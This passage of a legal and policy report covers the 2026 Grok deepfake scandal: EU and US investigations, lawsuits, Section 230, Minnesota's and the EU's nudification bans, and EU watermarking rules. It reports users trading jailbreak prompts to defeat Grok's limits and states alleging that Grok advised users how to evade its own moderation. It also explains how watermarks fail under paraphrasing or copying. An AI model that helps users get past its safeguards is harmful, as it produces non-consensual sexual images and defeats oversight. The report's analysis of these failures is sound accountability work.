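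The Commission therefore has to show that X did a poor job of foreseeing and preventing the pictures, and doesn't have to decide who made any particular one. Vergnolle studied X's three annual risk reports and found that none mentioned Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X's own service or a related system, and that X had to assess it either way.

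Her argument is persuasive for the Grok that answered people on X, since it had an account there and posted millions of pictures from it, but it is harder to apply to Grok's app and website. The Commission's notice concerns Grok's functions in X, so a decision against X might do little about pictures people make elsewhere. The EU's new ban on nudification tools deals with those more directly.

In January 2026, Commission officials told reporters that X's first fixes hadn't convinced them, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. On 3 December, Vergnolle still described the outcome as undecided.

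The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaches separate from the Grok cases, which SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* lists as deceptive design, poor transparency about advertising and too little data for researchers. The deceptive design was the blue checkmark, which the Commission said could expose users to scams. In July 2026 the Commission accepted measures X had proposed to fix breaches behind the fine, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026).

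X is nonetheless asking the EU's General Court to annul the fine, and in September the US Justice Department applied to support X. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) quotes a department official who called the case "regulatory overreach". A fine over Grok could well provoke a stronger reaction than this one over checkmarks. Vergnolle worries that such pressure will weaken enforcement, though the Commission says it is ready to defend its position in court.

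### Prosecutors and a Dutch foundation

Several other governments acted in January. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans on Grok. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation. Japan also opened one, and Canada widened an investigation it had begun in 2025.

French prosecutors suspected that Musk had encouraged the deepfake controversy to inflate X's value, according to a March 2026 Le Monde report that Vergnolle cites. To prove this, they would need evidence of his intent, which the Commission doesn't need. His bikini post on 31 December and X's boast a week later of record engagement are consistent with that suspicion, but also with him simply finding the controversy funny.

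In the Netherlands, a foundation called Offlimits went to court without waiting for a regulator. Its *Summons in Summary Proceedings* (2026) began a collective action in the District Court of Amsterdam, under a procedure for urgent cases. On 19 February the judge ordered Offlimits to serve the summons by 24 February, and it did so that day. A foundation can bring such a claim on behalf of a whole group, so victims don't have to sue in their own names. The summons shows how quickly a claim can reach a Dutch judge, but not the result.

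### American attorneys general and false promises

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into xAI in January. His office wrote in *Attorney General Bonta Launches Investigation into xAI, Grok* that the company appeared to be "facilitating the large-scale production" of intimate deepfakes. Later that month, a bipartisan group of 35 attorneys general demanded that xAI do more to prevent such images. Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern* notes that the attorneys general accepted that other AI systems had similar problems and that "bad actors" played a part, but argued that xAI had deliberately designed Grok to behave as it did.

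In March the City of Baltimore (2026) filed the first of the American government suits described here, under its consumer protection ordinance. The city argued that xAI's and X's rules against nonconsensual sexual content were deceptive because the companies were breaking those rules themselves through Grok.

Virginia and Oregon brought similar cases on 23 November. Both states accuse the companies of misleading the public about their safeguards. Oregon also argues that offering the tool without adequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). Virginia can seek up to $2,500 for each wilful violation and Oregon up to $25,000.

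The size of the penalty depends on what counts as one violation. Oregon wants the court to count each misrepresentation, omission or unconscionable tactic separately. Ten false statements would then cost $250,000, a small sum for SpaceX. The total could be far larger if a court counted each image, but Oregon doesn't appear to be asking for that. The states' requests for injunctions and the return of profits may matter more than the penalties.

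Suing over false promises has a big legal advantage, because a company's statements about its safeguards are plainly its own words, which Section 230 doesn't protect. But the claim addresses the company's advertising rather than the pictures the women object to. A developer that promised nothing would be much harder to sue this way. Oregon's additional claim deals with that problem, but it challenges the design of the tool, so it will probably face more of the defences that xAI is raising against private plaintiffs.

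### Suits by people in the pictures

Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York in January. In an interview with Fortune (2026), she described pictures of herself nearly naked with her toddler's backpack in the background. She alleges in her complaint that Grok agreed to stop making such images of her and then made many more. She asked for a restraining order, called the images a public nuisance and argued that Grok was "unreasonably dangerous as designed", according to The Verge (2026).

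Many other lawsuits followed. Three people from Tennessee, two of them minors, sued in federal court in San José on 16 March. *Tennessee Minors Sue Musk’s xAI, Alleging Grok Generated Sexually Explicit Images* (Hayek, 2026) reports that they want to represent everyone in the United States who is recognisable in a sexualised image that Grok made from a real one. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion* (2026) lists suits by two Arkansas families over images of their daughters and by a British member of parliament. A further class action accuses xAI of reusing abusive outputs to train Grok, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*.

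The plaintiffs can challenge Grok's design in two ways. The first is a negligence claim, which requires them to show that xAI failed to take reasonable care and that this caused their harm. Judges and juries often compare a company with its competitors, and one amended complaint accuses xAI of leaving out "industry-standard guardrails". Virginia likewise alleges that most major developers built their systems so that people couldn't use them to make sexualised images. Vergnolle cites reports that only two or three people worked on Grok's safety team for most of 2025. If true, this would help a negligence case considerably.

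Under product liability law, a plaintiff like St. Clair has to show that the chatbot's design was unreasonably dangerous, usually by pointing to a safer design that xAI could have used. She doesn't have to prove that xAI was careless. But she first has to persuade the court that a chatbot is a "product" and that this law, which judges developed mostly for physical injuries, also covers humiliation.

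xAI's own fix is the obvious evidence that a safer design was possible, since the share of pictures in minimal attire collapsed within two weeks. The Chinese court in the Hangzhou Ultraman case reasoned in just this way. American federal courts normally don't allow this, because companies might otherwise hesitate to fix anything. Plaintiffs can use a later fix to show that a safer design was feasible only if the company disputes it. They may therefore have to rely on the safeguards that other developers already had.

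### Section 230 when the system makes the picture

To use Section 230, xAI needs to argue that the user provided the picture Grok generated. Grok made it only because he chose the photo and typed the instruction. The maker of photo-editing software doesn't become the author of what people do with it, and neither does a website that lets users crop a picture or change its colours.

St. Clair's lawyers answer that "Material generated and published by Grok is xAI's own creation." Their argument seems stronger. Since a 2008 case about a flatmate-finding website, the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind the court in San José, has asked whether a service materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. In an undressed photograph, the harmful part is the body that the original didn't show, which Grok alone generated, though at the user's request. Being responsible "in part" is also enough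 under the statute, so the user's share of the responsibility doesn't clear xAI.

Grok also contributed far more to the pictures than Meta's AI allegedly did to the advertisement over which Meta lost this defence in March. On X, Grok's account posted the pictures, which makes it difficult for the company to claim that it was only hosting someone else's post. On the app, the user posts the picture, but a victim can still sue over the making of it.

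The courts haven't settled any of this. In *Outcry over Grok images highlights key US legal question about AI*, Swift (2026) warned at the start of the scandal that the controversy might not force them to decide. Web and news searches up to early December found only procedural rulings in the Grok cases, and none on Section 230.

The procedural rulings mostly concern where the cases should be heard and whether plaintiffs must be named. In San José, a judge let women in one proposed class action remain anonymous, finding their fear of retaliation reasonable (Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*). In late September, the court also refused to pause a similar suit or transfer it to Texas (Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). xAI did better in New York, where a judge declined in July to delay moving what appears to be St. Clair's case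 to Texas (Mealey's *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026)).

xAI has even sued St. Clair in Texas, on the ground that she broke its terms of service by suing in New York. Such terms could prove awkward for victims who use X. They should be much less of a problem for a woman who never had an account and whose photo somebody else uploaded.

If a court rules that Section 230 doesn't shield xAI, the plaintiffs will still have to prove their claims. SpaceX has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible litigation losses, according to the Minnesota filing. That sum also covers other claims, so it isn't an estimate of what the Grok pictures will cost.

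### xAI sues its users

In July 2026 xAI sued a user for the first time, a man in South Carolina. Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*, reports that he allegedly used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children. By late November xAI had brought at least three such suits in federal court. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, notes that other plaintiffs were meanwhile suing the company, arguing that xAI itself was to blame.

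xAI's position is that it forbids such pictures, that the people who made them deliberately got round its safeguards, and that it tightens its protections "as abusers change tactics". It says it suspends offenders' accounts and reports them to the police. Musk drew a line in January between nudity of "imaginary adult humans", which Grok was supposed to allow in its adult mode, and nudity of real people, which it wasn't.

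Much of this is reasonable. A man who asks for a classmate to be undressed in a photo has done something worse than anyone who only built the tool, and prosecutors rightly go after him first. xAI is also well placed to help, because it has records of who asked for what. Other image generators can produce similar pictures, as the attorneys general acknowledged.

The claim about determined abusers fits the people who traded "jailbreaks", prompts written to defeat Grok's limits, much better than it fits the first two weeks. During those weeks, users could put a stranger in a bikini without defeating a safeguard. Three lawsuits are also very few compared with millions of pictures, and only xAI could have stopped all the pictures at once. Techdirt, a technology blog, criticized the first suit in the headline *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User*.

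Both sides change their account of who makes the image to suit the case they are arguing. xAI blames its users in these suits, yet claims free speech protection for itself in its challenge to Minnesota's nudification law. Minnesota replied that only the users are speaking. That would defeat xAI's claim, but it is hard to reconcile with St. Clair's argument that the company itself created the pictures.

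### How fast each response came

| Date | Event | Days after the 29 December launch |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or 9 January | X limits image generation to paying users | 10 or 11 |
| 14 January | X announces a block on revealing edits of real people | 16 |
| 26 January | The Commission opens its investigation | 28 |
| 24 February | Offlimits serves its summons in Amsterdam | 57 |
| 16 March | The Tennessee plaintiffs sue | 77 |
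| 23 November | Virginia and Oregon sue | 329 |
| 3 December | The Commission has still not decided | 339 |

The company acted far sooner than anyone else, but still too late for most of the victims, because Grok had posted over four million images before the first restriction took effect. The Commission took two years to fine X in an earlier case. At that pace, it would reach a decision on Grok in January 2028.

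xAI probably would not have fixed the problem as quickly without outside pressure. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre records that the company went beyond the paywall under pressure from European regulators. The threat of a large fine may have achieved more in two weeks than the formal procedure did in the rest of the year, but such threats only work if companies believe that a penalty will eventually follow.

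xAI also concentrated on the part everyone could see. The public replies on X changed within days, while the app and website went on producing explicit pictures. No outsider could hold the company to its promises, either. In November the states alleged that Grok could still make nonconsensual sexual images and even advised users on how to get past its own moderation, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). Virginia's investigators had tested it shortly before filing and got inconsistent results. A court order would come much later than a voluntary fix, but xAI couldn't quietly drop it once the headlines had moved on.

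## May to December 2026: bans on tools that generate sexual deepfakes

People who sue xAI over Grok mostly have to rely on laws about false advertising, negligence or defective products. In 2026 Minnesota and the EU took a more direct approach by banning tools that generate sexual deepfakes. Minnesota's law, HF 1606, took effect on 1 August, and a federal appeals court paused it two months later. The EU's ban has applied only since 2 December.

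### Minnesota's HF 1606

In February 2026 three women told a Minnesota House committee that a man they had all trusted had used AI to make pornographic images of them and dozens of others. Jessica Guistolise, his friend for more than 20 years, said he had taken a family photo from her private Facebook account. At dinner with her husband she looks around and wonders, "who knows that I am one of them?" Another witness, Molly Kelly, stopped going to work because she didn't know where the pictures were. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office recounts their testimony in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), and argues that the harm begins when someone makes such an image, before anyone shares it.

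The bill passed by 197 votes to 1 across both chambers, and the governor signed it on 7 May. MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* describes the law as a shift from prohibiting harmful conduct to targeting the technology that enables it.

Under the Minnesota Legislature's *CHAPTER 72--H.F.No. 1606*, a realistic fake counts as "nudified" if it shows an intimate part that the original picture or video didn't. Whoever owns or controls a service must not let users make such fakes with it or make the fakes for them. A separate clause bans anyone from advertising or promoting such a service.

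The only exemption is for tools that require "substantial application of individualized technological or artistic skill and judgment" by the user, so typing a sentence isn't enough. There is no exception when the person depicted consents, or when the company tried in good faith to prevent the image.

In its complaint, xAI calculated that a company whose users had created 100,000 prohibited images could face civil penalties of up to $50 billion, at $500,000 per image. Its lawyers called that total "eye-popping", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk’s xAI sues Minnesota over nation’s first AI ‘nudification’ law* (2026).

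That is a maximum, and a judge could award far less. But 100,000 isn't an absurd number for a service of Grok's size. xAI told the court that in 2026 alone it had suspended 50,000 accounts and sent more than 70,000 reports to the American clearinghouse for missing and exploited children, though few of these probably had any link to Minnesota. Under the formula, the company's exposure also depends on how many pictures its worst users make, so one man who made 200 in an evening could cost it up to $100 million.

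### Two months in force

xAI sued Keith Ellison, Minnesota's attorney general, on 27 July, and two days later asked for an emergency order to stop him enforcing the law against it. Judge Donovan Frank refused on 31 July. As Frank (2026) explained in a two-page *Order*, xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the bill, which suggested that the harm wasn't immediate. He had asked the two sides to agree on a truce until he could hold a proper hearing, but they couldn't.

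After that hearing, on 4 September, he also refused a preliminary injunction. He wrote that if xAI had "genuinely feared irreparable harm" it would have acted sooner, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). The state could point to opponents of Minnesota's ban on prediction markets, which was due to take effect on the same day. They had sued within days of its signing or even earlier, which gave the court time to rule before August.

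Frank called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them for later in the case, including whether the nudification law violates the First Amendment, MPR News (2026) reported. xAI appealed the same day. Miller (2026) reported for MLex on 9 September that Frank had also refused to suspend the law during the appeal.

The Eighth Circuit then suspended Minnesota's ban on 2 October. The one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), a blog post that relies on a CBS report.

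The pause is hard to reconcile with the court's other decisions in 2026. In February it had refused to block Minnesota's election deepfake law because a legislator waited 16 months to ask. xAI waited less than three months, so perhaps the judges thought that was quick enough. But in another case that year, the Eighth Circuit had ruled that even people who will probably win a free speech claim must separately show irreparable harm, and Frank had found that xAI hadn't shown it. Judges also normally consider who is likely to win before they grant this kind of order. The pause may therefore hint that they see some merit in xAI's constitutional argument, though one unexplained sentence is very weak evidence of that.

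It is also unclear whom the pause protects. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026), a Reuters story, describes the whole law as on hold. But xAI had asked Frank to bar enforcement against xAI, and Ellison is the only defendant. If the appeal order is equally narrow, Ellison could still sue an ordinary nudification site, and a woman in Minnesota might still be able to sue xAI herself. A news search covering 1 October to early December found no later ruling in the case, and no court has yet decided whether the law is constitutional.

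### A different Grok for one state

By the time Frank ruled in September, xAI had changed its product in Minnesota. The company said it had disabled nudification for users there and put special restrictions on its image generator, Grok Imagine. It also reported moderating over 10% more of the image-editing prompts that came from the state (Ticong, *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*, 2026).

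So the law changed a large developer's conduct before the state had collected any penalty. The change is also slightly embarrassing for xAI because its own rules already prohibited nudifying real people everywhere. Minnesota's lawyers cited the company's statement that it could turn the feature off selectively, which suggests that complying with the ban isn't a great burden.

The 10% figure is harder to interpret because it doesn't show what the extra blocked requests were for. Some were presumably attempts to undress people, but others may have been harmless, since a company that risks half a million dollars per mistake has a strong reason to block anything close to a violation. It is unclear whether xAI kept the restrictions after the October order.

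Restricting the tool based on the user's location wouldn't fully protect xAI. Suppose a man in Wisconsin uses it to make a nude image from a photo of a woman in Minneapolis. The restrictions for Minnesota users wouldn't apply to him, but the statute lets her sue xAI in Minnesota because she lives there. xAI would surely object that one state can't set the rules for another, and a court might agree.

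### Does the Minnesota law cover too much?

xAI accepts that Minnesota has a legitimate interest in stopping people from spreading fake nudes of others. Its main argument is overbreadth. Under this doctrine, a court can strike down a law as a whole if it would punish a substantial amount of protected speech compared with what it may properly forbid. That is a difficult test, because some of what HF 1606 forbids, such as child sexual abuse images, has no First Amendment protection at all.

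The state first replies that the law regulates a tool rather than speech, much as other laws restrict lock picks or software for breaking copy protection. If that is right, the court would apply intermediate scrutiny, which is easier to satisfy than the strict scrutiny that California's and Hawaii's election laws failed. The skill exemption supports this argument, since the same picture is legal if an artist makes it by hand and illegal if a chatbot makes it. But deciding whether a tool breaks the law requires looking at what its pictures show, which seems a lot like regulating content. The exemption also slightly undermines the state's purpose, because a skilfully made fake humiliates the woman just as much.

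The law's weakest point is that it has no consent exception. An adult who asks an AI system for a nude picture of herself harms nobody. The state answers that she can take a nude photo instead, which is true but doesn't help a patient who wants to see how she might look after reconstructive surgery. The precedents also help the state less than they seem to. Minnesota's highest court has upheld a law against sharing intimate images, but that law punishes people who share them without consent, while HF 1606 applies regardless of consent.

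A better defence is that a consent exception might make the ban ineffective, because a website can't easily check whether the woman in a photo has consented. RAINN, an American organisation against sexual violence, told Minnesota legislators that fewer than half of the apps in one study asked about consent. A legislature could reasonably decide that only a flat ban would work. But it could instead require proof of consent, and a court applying strict scrutiny would ask why it hadn't.

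How the law applies to satire is less clear. xAI gave the example of a male politician turned into a shirtless strongman. Minnesota's lawyers reply that the law exempts parody entirely, because it covers only pictures that a reasonable person would believe. But they also write that the strongman picture is allowed as long as nobody makes it with an automatic tool, and they suggest Photoshop, which implies that an AI version might be illegal.

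One problem is the statute's definition of an intimate part, which comes from Minnesota's criminal code. In its complaint, xAI said the definition covers parts of the body that people routinely show in public, Fortune (2026) reported. The state partly agrees with this. Its lawyers argue that a competitive swimmer chooses to appear in a Speedo, but a fake that puts one on a man who was photographed fully dressed takes that choice away from him. That is a fair account of what many women objected to in Grok's bikini pictures, few of which were nudes. It also brings the law much closer to banning ordinary swimwear pictures, which makes it easier for xAI to come up with harmless examples.

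The biggest risk for companies is that good safeguards are no defence. If an image generator received a million requests to undress someone and blocked 99.9% of them, the thousand that got through could cost the company $500 million. Minnesota responds that xAI clearly knows how to identify abuse, since it can count the accounts it suspends, but has still failed to stop it. That is a good reason to hold xAI responsible, but not to fine a more careful competitor the same amount per picture.

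xAI also says Minnesota could rely on existing laws, such as the Take It Down Act. Here the state has much the stronger case. Those laws mostly depend on somebody finding the image, or on police identifying the person who shared it, and more than half of victims don't know who that was, according to RAINN's testimony. The state's lawyers compare this to setting out buckets in a flooding room when someone could fix the leak.

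Minnesota's case seems strong for banning tools that make realistic nudes of people who haven't agreed to them, and much weaker for banning whatever else the law covers. xAI still has to show that this second category is substantial. The state points out that the company has given only a few examples of protected Grok output that the law would affect, and no figures on how much there is.

### The EU's ban

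The European Commission's first proposal for the Digital Omnibus, the package that amended the AI Act in 2026, did not change the Act's list of banned practices. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that several political groups in the European Parliament and several national governments then pushed to add intimate deepfakes and child sexual abuse material. The final package added both to the list.

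*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the new wording of Article 5. One clause bans marketing, putting into service or using an AI system that generates realistic material depicting an identifiable person's intimate parts, or depicting that person in sexually explicit activities. Unlike Minnesota's law, this clause covers audio, so it could apply to a fake recording of someone having sex. The other clause bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material, as defined in a 2011 EU directive.

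The ban on intimate fakes applies only if the person depicted hasn't consented. Under the Act, consent must be "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit", and it must cover the generation of that material. A woman who has posted holiday photos or sent her boyfriend a real nude has not thereby agreed to a fake one. Making the ban depend on consent avoids xAI's objection to the Minnesota law, but it leaves developers with the problem of checking consent.

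Unlike Minnesota, the EU also allows general image generators that have reasonable safeguards. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of suitable safeguards. The provider of the image generator that stops 99.9% of requests would have a good argument that it complies, but the provider of Grok, as it worked on X in early January, almost certainly would not.

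"Reasonable" is hard to define. The Commission's main guidance on banned practices dates from February 2025, and Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, notes that it doesn't cover the new prohibitions. A regulator could test a system by sending it a few hundred typical requests and counting the failures, but someone would still have to decide how many failures are acceptable.

| | Minnesota's HF 1606 | EU AI Act, Article 5 |
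|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Whoever owns or controls the service, and anyone who advertises it | Whoever supplies the system, and deployers who use it for this purpose |
| Forbidden output | Realistic pictures and video of intimate parts | Realistic pictures, video and audio of intimate parts or sexual activity; child sexual abuse material |
| Consent | No exception | Allowed with explicit consent to that material |
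| Good safeguards | No defence | A defence for general systems, if the safeguards are reasonable |
| Maximum penalty | $500,000 per access, download or use | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Position in early December 2026 | Paused during xAI's appeal | In force since 2 December |

The EU's maximum fine rises with a company's turnover, but only above €500 million, where the 7% takes effect. A company would need a turnover of more than €700 billion to face a fine of €50 billion. Minnesota's maximum rises with the number of pictures, so even a tiny website could theoretically owe $35 million for 70 of them. The EU's method is easier to defend as proportionate, but Minnesota's gives a company a stronger reason to prevent the last few failures.

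### Countries without an enforcer

Each EU country must designate an authority to enforce the Act. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcing the ban, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). The ban still applies in those countries, but people there who find an illegal app may have no authority to report it to.

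This gap matters less for Grok than for smaller services. The Commission's AI Office can supervise Grok without waiting for Belgium, because xAI makes both the service and the underlying model. National authorities normally supervise small apps that run on somebody else's model, and most nudification tools are probably of this kind.

### Models, downloads and hidden operators

Both laws are easier to apply to a company that runs a finished service under its own name than to companies further up the supply chain. The EU ban covers AI "systems", so a company that only supplies a general-purpose model to app makers seems to fall outside it, unless it also offers the model to the public as a chatbot or an image generator. Minnesota's "software, program, or other service" is broad enough to cover a model, but the supplier could argue that the person nudifying the picture is the app's user, not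 its own, and that the supplier never let that person do anything.

Downloadable models are harder still, because once someone has a copy on his own computer, the developer can't see his requests, improve the filter or close his account. Minnesota's law mentions downloads, and each one could carry the full penalty. The developer might claim the skill exemption by arguing that installing a model takes some expertise. That argument looks weak, because the exemption depends on skill in shaping the picture, and someone who has installed the model can still get a nude by typing one sentence.

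To try to meet the EU test, a developer could train a model to refuse such requests before releasing it, but users can often undo this training. The add-ons in the Chinese Ultraman cases, which taught a general model to draw one character, show how easily users can specialise a model. Regulators may treat whoever publishes a nudification add-on as the provider of a new system. They would then have to find that person, and the original developer could argue that it had acted reasonably.

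Neither ban does much to solve the older problem of website operators who hide their identity. Minnesota argues that it has to target tools because the people who use them are so hard to identify. That argument is persuasive for xAI, which has lawyers, revenue and a known address, but less so for a site registered through a shell company, whose operator may be no easier to find than its customers.

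NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December, one day into the ban, that people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular nudification websites. That is far too soon to judge the ban, and some of the sites may yet close or block European visitors. But their operators had known about the ban since the summer, and Grok changed in Minnesota within weeks of that state's law taking effect.

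Minnesota's advertising clause may be more useful than its headline penalty when the operator is hidden. RAINN told legislators that nudification services advertise on mainstream social media with slogans like "Undress Any Girl You Want." The social network could probably invoke Section 230 for an advertisement that somebody else wrote, and HF 1606 leaves that protection intact. But Section 230 doesn't protect a marketer or influencer who promotes the site in his own words, and he may well live in the United States even if the operator doesn't.

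## August to December 2026: duties to mark AI output in the EU and California

Image generators mostly produce pictures that nobody wants to ban. For these, the EU and California rely on marks that identify AI output, as China had already done for 11 months. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act and California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) both began to apply on 2 August 2026. They put the main burden on developers and depend heavily on marks that people can't see.

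### Article 50

A developer must put a machine-readable mark on its system's output and give people a way to detect the mark. Under the European Commission's July guidelines, a developer that marks every picture but provides no detector breaks the rule. The duty covers images, video, audio and text, but not source code, very short text such as captions, or messages that only machines read.

Routine edits, such as removing red eye, sharpening a picture or translating text, don't need a mark either. Replacing a face does, because it changes what the picture means.

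Deployers must visibly label deepfakes, which the Act defines more widely than usual to include realistic fakes of objects, places and events, even ones that don't exist but plausibly could. An advertisement that uses AI to make a product look better than it is can count as a deepfake, but a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower doesn't, since nobody would believe it. The duty applies even if the deployer didn't mean to deceive anyone, and the deployer must consider everyone likely to see the fake, including children.

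Deployers must still disclose a deepfake in an obviously artistic, satirical or fictional work, but they can do so without spoiling the work. This is less strict than California's election law, whose label would have filled the screen in many parody videos. The lighter rule applies only if the audience can tell that the work is art or satire. Nothing in Dawn O'Brien's planned picture of President Trump endorsing Hawaii's governor marked it as a joke, so a professional who posted something similar in the EU would probably need the ordinary label.

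Deployers must also label AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, such as an article on a town council's decision. They can leave the label off if a knowledgeable person has reviewed the substance and somebody takes editorial responsibility. Checking the spelling isn't enough, and an editor who has AI rewrite the article after approving it loses the exemption. Newspapers should meet these conditions easily, so the duty applies mainly to websites that publish unreviewed AI articles. The owners of those sites seem the least likely to add a label.

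Developers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to start marking, and pictures made before 2 August don't need marks. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones, so a start-up with a turnover of €1 million could be fined at most €30,000.

### The Code of Practice

Article 50 requires marking to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as is technically feasible. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) turns these four requirements into engineering tasks. Developers who sign the voluntary code agree to mark images, audio and video with both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark, because no single technique is good enough yet. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it gets only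 the watermark, and very short text gets neither.

Signatories must also provide a free detector. Those with fewer than a million monthly users can charge people who use it heavily, but not journalists, researchers or regulators. Different watermarks generally need different detectors, so someone checking a suspicious picture may have to try several. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to reduce this problem, for example by running a joint detector or by adding a public "signpost" to each file that shows which detector to use. Some companies already share a watermark. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, NVIDIA and OpenAI among Google's partners on its SynthID watermark and related work.

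Deployers who sign agree to put the letters "AI" on a deepfake where people will notice them. In a video, the label must appear at the beginning and, where possible, at regular intervals. Repeating the label makes it harder to trim out than China's, which need only appear for the first two seconds.

The EU also differs from China on privacy. A Chinese file carries a reference number that could help investigators trace the user, whereas the Commission's guidelines tell developers not to process information about who created the content. WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that works with video, was still worried about the code's second draft, arguing that people disagree about what counts as personal data in signed metadata and that developers would handle it inconsistently without clearer instructions.

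By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed, 103 of them to the section for developers, according to the European Commission's list. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but also Lufthansa and Barcelona's provincial council, so the total is a poor measure of how many image generators mark their output. Neither xAI nor Midjourney, a popular image generator, was on the list.

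Companies that don't sign the code must still obey Article 50. They have to convince national authorities that their own methods are adequate, and the European Commission warns that different authorities will assess this individually. Signing the code is not conclusive proof of compliance.

### How marks and detectors work, and how they fail

Signed metadata is a record attached to a file. The developer's software notes that AI made the picture, computes a short string of characters from the picture and the note, and signs that string with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if anyone has altered the picture or the note. IPTC, which sets technical standards for news media, considers C2PA the only technology that meets the code's description. C2PA is an open standard from a coalition of technology and media companies.

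A valid signature is strong evidence, because forging one requires the key. But a screenshot loses signed metadata just as it loses China's implicit labels, and a platform may discard the record when it processes an upload. A missing record therefore doesn't show that a picture is real. Signing also works only if the developer keeps the key secret, which is difficult when the model runs on a user's own computer, and the code makes an exception for this situation.

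An invisible watermark is part of the content itself. To watermark a picture, software changes many pixels by amounts too small to notice, in a pattern that depends on a secret key. A detector then measures how strongly the pattern is present. Because the pattern covers the whole picture, some of it can survive cropping or compression.

Text works differently. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and it often has several reasonable choices for the next one. In a simple scheme, a key sorts the possible tokens into two halves at each step, and the model slightly favours one half. Suppose that favoured tokens make up 50% of ordinary text and 60% of watermarked text:

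| Passage | Favoured tokens expected with a watermark | Expected without one | Chance that ordinary text reaches the watermarked figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 30 | 25 | About 1 in 10 |
| 200 tokens | 120 | 100 | About 3 in 1,000 |
| 200 tokens, half of them rewritten | 110 | 100 | About 1 in 11 |

Flagging everyone in the first row as having used AI would be wrong far too often, which is why the code exempts very short text. Watermarks work poorly after paraphrasing, as the last row shows, and where the model has little choice of words, as in a list of dates. Developers may therefore restrict their text detectors to verified experts until the technology improves.

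*The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* reported that experts rejected the claim that watermarks degrade AI writing (Uuk, 2026). Their view is plausible for a scheme like the one Anthropic described in August for marking text from its Claude models, because the model mostly chooses among words that would have fitted anyway.

Someone who wants to deceive people can try to damage a watermark or copy one onto a genuine photograph. Copying may be the more worrying attack in the long run, since it could make real evidence of a crime look AI-made. The code requires developers to test for both attacks.

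A developer can also store a perceptual hash, or fingerprint, of each output and compare suspicious files against its database. The fingerprint isn't in the file, so nobody can strip it out. But this method only identifies that developer's own output, can miss heavily edited copies, and can't cover a model that people run on their own machines. A database describing everything customers have made is also a privacy risk. Under the code, fingerprints are optional and aren't sufficient alone.

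Forensic detectors look for traces that image generators leave by accident. Forensic detection doesn't require the developer's help, so it is the only one of these methods that could work on output from a company that refuses to mark anything. But the traces change as generators change. Bontcheva and colleagues judged that these detectors weren't yet mature enough to meet the Act's requirements.

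Even a fairly accurate detector can mislead people when most pictures are real. Suppose a feed contains 1,000 pictures, 50 of them AI-made, and a detector flags 90% of the AI-made pictures and 5% of the real ones. It would flag 45 AI-made pictures and about 48 real ones, so more than half of its warnings would be wrong. Chinese artists had this kind of problem when platforms marked their drawings as possible AI.

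### Tests without a pass mark

Under the code, developers must test whether their marks survive ordinary handling, including compression, cropping, screenshots and translation, and whether a picture's mark survives when someone prints and scans the picture or films it on a screen. They must also measure how often their detectors make mistakes, using content of different lengths and kinds.

But the code sets no minimum share of marks that must survive and no maximum error rate. No recognised benchmarks existed when the drafters published it, so developers can use their own tests until better ones emerge. A company that tests its marks against easy edits could report better results than one that tests more honestly.

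The code doesn't require companies to publish these results, though authorities can ask for the documentation. Public reporting was one of four areas that WITNESS wanted the drafters to strengthen. It would help a lot, because researchers could then repeat a company's test and check its figures. A useful report would give the share of marks that survive each type of edit and the share of genuine photographs that the detector wrongly flags. Both figures are needed because a detector that flags every image would catch all the fakes but also wrongly flag all the genuine photographs.

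### California's AI Transparency Act

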